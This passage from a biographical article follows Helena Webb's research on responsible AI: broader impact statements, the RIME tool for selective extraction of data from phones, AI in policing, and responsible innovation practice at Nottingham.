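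Prunkl and colleagues recommend that conferences explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers will judge them. They call for guidance, training and example statements, but warn that overly prescriptive guidance produces boilerplate. They suggest prizes, citations of good statements and outside experts in peer review as incentives. They also want organisers to publish data on how the requirement is working and to debate publicly whether to keep it.

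Some of these proposals address criticisms of the requirement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported it but warned that it could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Expert review would make it harder to get an empty statement past the conference, but would further strain the reviewing system. Another criticism is that the requirement puts the burden on individual researchers, when preventing harm takes many people. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, accept that others share the responsibility, but argue that researchers are numerous enough to be worth mobilising. Prunkl and colleagues propose giving researchers specialists to consult.

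The timing of the statements is harder to fix. Researchers write them after finishing the research, so a statement can change their next project but not the one it describes. The recommendations would improve the statements but wouldn't get researchers to write them earlier.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a question in a checklist that authors submit with their paper. On the 2025 checklist, authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative social impacts by answering yes, no or not applicable, and give a reason. This takes less time than writing a full statement, but makes it easier to treat ethics as a box to tick, which was one of the dangers the 2021 paper identified.

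Webb's co-authors on the paper included Leike, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), and Dafoe, a leading figure in AI governance. The paper is about how a conference should run an ethics requirement, so it doesn't show what Webb thinks about the risks of advanced AI.

### Teaching and hackathons

Webb was already helping to provide the kind of training that the paper recommends. According to the University of Oxford, she helped develop and lead a new undergraduate course there on ethics and responsible innovation, and ran one-day workshops on research ethics at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. With Jirotka and others, she also developed the "ethical hackathon", which adds ethical questions to the usual hackathon format of teams competing to build something in a short time. In summer 2018 she was a co-investigator on a related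 pilot, LabHackathon Zimbabwe, in which students competed to build cheap, reproducible equipment, such as centrifuges and magnetic stirrers, for African science laboratories.

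## What has Webb done at Nottingham, and what is her position now?

Webb joined Nottingham in August 2021. She already knew Liz Dowthwaite and Virginia Portillo there, who had written a 2019 study of algorithms with her, and Derek McAuley, who had worked on UnBias. *A Response to Draft Online Safety Bill* (Ramchurn, Middleton and colleagues, 2021) gives her first title as Transitional Assistant Professor at Horizon, the university's digital economy research institute. She was later promoted to Assistant Professor, probably in 2024. An undated item in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *News* congratulates her and Neelima Sailaja on their promotion, and it appears beside news of a 2024 paper. Webb still had the old title in April 2024, when she recorded an episode of the Living With AI Podcast, *Trustworthy and Useful Tools for Mobile Phone Extraction*. She had the new one by March 2025, when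 she spoke in RAi UK's webinar series *In Conversation with* (2025). Her Nottingham staff profile also lists her as Assistant Professor, and there is no sign of a change in 2026.

Since moving to Nottingham, Webb has done much of her work in two national programmes, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, pays for both.

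### The TAS Hub and the Online Safety Bill

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human control. The TAS Hub, a team from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London, was due to start work in September 2020, according to the Mixed Reality Laboratory's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*. It coordinates a £33 million programme of research groups around the country. In 2021 its director was Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, and McAuley was his deputy. Webb contributed through individual projects.

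Her first contribution, within weeks of her arrival, was a response to a parliamentary committee's call for evidence on the draft Online Safety Bill, written with Ramchurn, McAuley and three others in September 2021. Its passage on misinformation cites Webb's papers from the Digital Wildfire years. They advised the government to leave misinformation out of the Bill unless it could define which misleading content harms society and monitor what companies remove. They warned that platforms would otherwise make subjective decisions about the truth and might keep their reasons confidential.

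The response also asked for stricter rules. It recommended that platforms assess the harm to a child who sees a lot of minor bullying over a year, even if no single post is serious enough to count. It also recommended that they repeat their risk assessments whenever the type or volume of content changes, because an AI filter may make new kinds of mistakes on material unlike its training data.

The advice on bullying does not fit well with the advice on misinformation. On bullying, the response left the definition of "low-level harmful content" to Ofcom, the regulator, even though that term is also hard to define.

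### Why phone extraction lost people's trust

The TAS Hub project that best shows Webb's approach was on mobile phone extraction, the copying of data from a suspect's, witness's or complainant's phone for a criminal investigation. It ran from 1 April 2023 to 31 July 2024, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy and Useful Tools for Mobile Phone Extraction*. Webb and Dowthwaite, a social psychologist, interviewed people involved in the process. Anna-Maria Piskopani, a legal scholar, reviewed the law. The software company Telemarq built a tool, and Hargs Solutions provided expertise in digital forensics.

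Webb explained on the podcast that, until recently, police often copied everything on a phone by default, including messages and photos from years before the alleged crime. She said this created backlogs because officers had far too much to read. It also let police and lawyers see private material unrelated to the case, much of it about the owner's friends and family. Webb had already co-written a 2023 paper on smart homes that treats privacy as something people share. Phones raise the same difficulty because the owner can consent only for themselves.

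Complainants had particular reasons to be wary. Webb said that, according to campaign groups, police had told some victims they would not pursue a case without the phone. Victims who handed it over could wait a long time to get it back. Someone who has just suffered a serious assault may need that phone to reach the people who support them. Some people withdrew their complaints, and others never reported the crime.

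Police have legal powers to seize a phone, but Webb said they tend to ask for consent, particularly from complainants and witnesses. Defence lawyers often advise suspects to refuse. Under newer guidance, police should copy data selectively where they can.

The interviews covered police, lawyers and victim support organisations. Webb had assumed that police technology was fairly centralised, and was surprised to find that each force buys its own. Practices may therefore differ widely between forces, which limits how far the team can generalise. Recruitment was a more serious problem. Dowthwaite said that victim support agencies rely mostly on volunteers and often could not spare two hours, while some people refused to take part because they distrusted the police. As a result, the project, which was about trust, missed some of the people whose views it most needed.

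### How RIME works

The team's tool is called RIME (Responsible Investigation of Mobile Environments). An earlier TAS Hub award funded the first version. Webb, Fitzroy-Dale and colleagues (2024) describe in *Responsible AI in Policing* how the tool works and where its AI features had problems.

RIME begins with selective extraction, which shows investigators part of a phone's contents instead of capturing the whole device. They can filter that part by criteria such as dates and contact names. In a case about an assault on a Saturday night, for example, they might look only at that weekend's messages between the complainant and the suspect. They can then study the selection with aids such as a timeline of people's movements or a word cloud of the terms two people use most. Webb said the tool can also connect data from several devices.

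The messages will still mention people who have nothing to do with the crime, so RIME can hide their identities. It finds names with a named entity recognition model, a type of AI that picks out words referring to people, places and so on. It finds phone numbers and email addresses with conventional software, which works well because these follow fixed formats. RIME then replaces each identifier with an invented one and keeps an index linking the two.

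Because of the index, the same person keeps the same pseudonym throughout. An investigator can see that the suspect messaged one person 40 times, for example, but not who that person is. With random replacements, the 40 messages might seem to involve 40 people. If the contact becomes important to the case, the investigator can restore the real name.

RIME is weakest at handling names, and may give one man three pseudonyms if he appears as "Bob", "B" and "Robert". The team also tried large language models for finding personal details, but the older type of model did better than any language model small enough to run locally. That comparison dates from 2024 and may not hold for today's small models. Webb and colleagues chose well-tested techniques over the newest ones, and used no AI where ordinary software was quicker or more accurate.

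### The classifier that lacked examples

A more ambitious feature sorted messages into categories and displayed the result as a pie chart. The categories included messages that might be argumentative and messages "of evidentiary interest". The feature sorted them with a neural network, which learns to recognise a category from examples people have already labelled.

The team had trouble finding suitable examples. Ethical and legal rules restrict researchers from collecting large amounts of real people's phone data, and invented messages may be poor imitations. People also rarely mention a crime outright in a text, instead using slang or emojis, and slang varies by region. A network trained on one city's slang could miss a drug deal arranged in another city's, or flag an innocent phrase that looks suspicious. More computing power would not solve this, because the training data lacks the information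 the network needs. A shortage of examples had also hampered Digital Wildfire's software for recognising counter-speech.

A wrong pseudonym is a nuisance that an investigator may notice, but a wrong category is harder to spot because an officer with thousands of messages to read may never open the ones the chart leaves out. Piskopani said more generally on the podcast that investigators should never over-rely on such tools and should check their findings against other evidence.

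### What a better tool cannot settle

RIME is open source, so anyone can read its code. Webb argued for this partly on grounds of justice, saying that if data from a tool helps to convict someone, the defence should be able to look for errors in the tool. She said commercial products were very expensive, and that she had found the ones she tried "quite incomprehensible". RIME also lets the prosecution, the defence or an independent body analyse the same collected data with their own software.

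This does not remove the conflict over what to collect. Webb and colleagues found that even when police prefer a selective extraction, the defence or the Crown Prosecution Service may want everything. *R v Allan*, which the paper cites, shows why. The rape prosecution collapsed in 2017 after messages from the complainant's phone reached the defence very late. Selective extraction protects privacy by deciding early what is relevant, but in some cases nobody will know by then. Open code would let a defence lawyer check how RIME handled the messages it collected, but not messages outside the chosen dates.

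Other obstacles were more mundane. Extraction tools produce enormous files, which police staff open on old, slow computers. The team asked people in the field what they wanted, and a common request was smaller reports in a more accessible format.

Webb said on the podcast that part of researchers' responsibility is "not to overstate the capacity for the digital tools to address these problems". The groups involved want different things, and the organisation of the criminal justice system has entrenched some of their disagreements. The conclusion of the 2024 paper repeats the warning about overstating what the tools can do.

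Even if the main problems are organisational, software is still useful, because guidance that tells police to copy selectively will have little effect if they lack a usable way of doing it. Dowthwaite also reported that members of the public who first said they would never hand over a phone were reassured when they heard how selective extraction worked, and that they might not have to part with the phone at all. Webb said that professionals responded very positively. These were reactions to a description or a demonstration, though, and the team reported no trial showing that RIME shortened investigations or made victims more willing to continue with a case.

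### Webb on AI in policing

*Responsible AI in Policing* also covers technology other than phones, and its examples help to explain Webb's caution. Durham police worked with the University of Cambridge on HART, a tool that helped officers decide whether to keep a suspect in custody or offer them a place on a programme to divert them from crime. It estimated the risk of reoffending from 34 categories of information, including postcode. Critics said the system could create a feedback loop by directing police attention to areas that already had high recorded crime, where officers would then record more of it. The tool's designers had also made it avoid false negatives, so it labelled too many people high-risk and excluded them from the programme. Durham stopped using HART in 2021 because the force lacked resources, not because of these criticisms.

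In a case that the civil rights group Liberty supported, the courts first found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition lawful, then unlawful on appeal. The appeal judges considered the interference with human rights proportionate, but held that the force had not done enough to check for racial and gender bias, or to document whom it was looking for and why. The force paused its use of the technology until a 2023 report by the National Physical Laboratory found that it had become more accurate. Webb and colleagues point out that an unbiased system can still be unfair if police use it mainly to watch certain groups.

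They judge the police against the philosopher Shannon Vallor's account of responsibility, which requires an organisation to accept responsibility, understand that it owes this to other people, attend to those who are vulnerable, and sustain the effort. They credit the National Police Chiefs' Council with beginning to meet the first two requirements by publishing a covenant on using AI. They are less satisfied with progress on the other two, citing continuing worries about privacy and bias, and tools such as HART that police forces adopt and then abandon.

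Webb and colleagues ask police forces to research each use of AI carefully and to consider the people and equipment around it. They do not call for forces to stop using AI. Their advice is rather general, and the paper sets no threshold of accuracy or public support below which a force should not use a tool.

### RAi UK and the partnership with Texas

RAi UK funds research on responsible AI and tries to connect the people doing it. UKRI has invested £35 million in it, according to RAi UK's *Responsible AI UK joins Partnership on AI to strengthen global AI governance*. Ramchurn is its chief executive, and RAi UK's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) names Gina Neff of Cambridge as his deputy and Matt Jones as chief operating officer. Webb's known role was to lead one of the funded projects, a partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems that ran from 2024 to 2025.

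Good Systems is a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin that aims to align AI with the public good. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2025) defines a "good" system as a partnership between people and AI that strengthens people's agency. The programme's six main teams study subjects such as public cameras, misinformation, robots and smart hand tools for skilled trades. Good Systems already had a relationship with the TAS Hub before Webb's project. Ramchurn and two colleagues had visited Austin in March 2022, according to Good Systems. Webb's project was meant to strengthen that relationship and bring in new members, including people outside universities and from the Global South. RAi UK's *International Partnerships* lists Webb as project lead, with the University of Missouri, Southampton and King's as further partners.

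Webb presented the partnership twice in March 2025, first in the webinar with Pepita Barnard, a research fellow at Horizon, and eight days later with Barnard and Dowthwaite at the Royal Society in London. The London event, RAi UK's *Impact Accelerator and International Partnerships Networking Event* (2025), brought project teams together before their funding ended.

RAi UK's *Misinformation/Disinformation and Generative AI* lists three outputs linked to the partnership. One is the policing paper, which Webb's team presented at a TAS symposium in Austin in September 2024. Another is an account of a nurse-led workshop on responsible AI in health research, held at the University of Missouri in 2025. The third is TAME Pain, a project on assessing patients' pain from recordings of their speech.

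These outputs are limited evidence of what the partnership achieved. The policing paper acknowledges TAS Hub grants for the phone project and RIME, so most of that work would probably have been done without the Texas link. The other two are closer to what an international network might be expected to produce, but the list does not show that Webb worked on them. A partnership like this succeeds if people who met through it go on to do research together, and a project of a year or so is too short to show that.

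### Making responsible research routine

Webb has also worked on helping researchers who may agree with responsible research and innovation (RRI) but not know how to put it into practice. In 2022 she, Portillo, Dowthwaite, Bernd Stahl and others produced a set of printable *RRI prompts and practice cards*. Each card highlights one of 18 aspects of RRI that may matter to a project, according to the University of Nottingham's list of Webb's outputs. A team can use the cards to reflect on its work and plan RRI activities.

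Unlike the broader impact statements that Webb had studied at Oxford, the cards can shape a project while its plans are still open. But researchers don't have to act on a card, so the cards will help willing researchers more than reluctant ones. In 2022 and 2023 Webb also worked on a project, led by Alan Chamberlain and Chris Greenhalgh, to support responsible practices across the TAS network. It included a study of how artists apply responsibility in their work, as Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS RRI* describes.

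In *Implementing responsible innovation* (2024), Stahl, Portillo, Webb and nine others consider who should make sure that this happens. They observe that academic discussion has concentrated on individual projects and on the policies of funders and institutions, and they examine the "meso-level", the layer or layers in between. A research institute such as Horizon is an example. A project that lasts 16 months can hardly train its own ethics specialists, and a university-wide policy may be too general to help it. An institute can keep experienced people and materials such as the cards, and offer them to one project after another. This would ease the burden that impact statements placed on individual researchers, as long as the institute's funding lasts.

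Training is another way to make the practice last. Webb teaches RRI to doctoral students at Horizon, and in 2023 she was one of more than 20 authors of *Assessing responsible innovation training*, again with Stahl as first author. The paper notes broad agreement that researchers should receive such training, but much less agreement beyond that.

### Webb's position now

Webb belongs to Responsible Digital Futures, a Nottingham research group that celebrated its first anniversary in March 2026. The group says it studies how people can design, use and eventually retire digital technologies in ways that are acceptable, desirable and sustainable. Stahl, a professor in the School of Computer Science who had worked with Webb on Digital Wildfire, was sending out the invitations to the group's monthly talks in June 2026 (Stahl, 2026). Piskopani has presented her research on online misogyny to the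 group. Webb is also an associate member of the university's Mixed Reality Lab and its Cyber Security group.

Webb co-convenes the undergraduate module Software in Society and previously helped run modules on software specification and quality assurance. She supervises undergraduate, master's and doctoral students on socio-technical projects.

Two projects that her profile lists as current were due to end in winter 2025. EFRESH was about how to study online communities effectively, responsibly and safely, and W-WATI was about the internet and wellbeing at work. Several shorter projects finished earlier, including a 2022 project on the ethical black box in dialogue between people and robots, and a study of moderating encrypted messages in Zimbabwe.

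Two other projects have later dates, though the profile does not specify Webb's role in either. ArcAIArt, due to run until spring 2028, is about using AI responsibly to make, archive, preserve and reactivate artworks. The other was due to begin in autumn 2025 and aims to use AI to improve decisions about kidney offers, where clinicians have to decide whether to accept a donor kidney for a patient or wait for one that might be more suitable. Webb worked on an earlier project about these decisions in 2021 and 2022, which looked at machine learning models that could provide explanations of their predictions to the clinicians using them.
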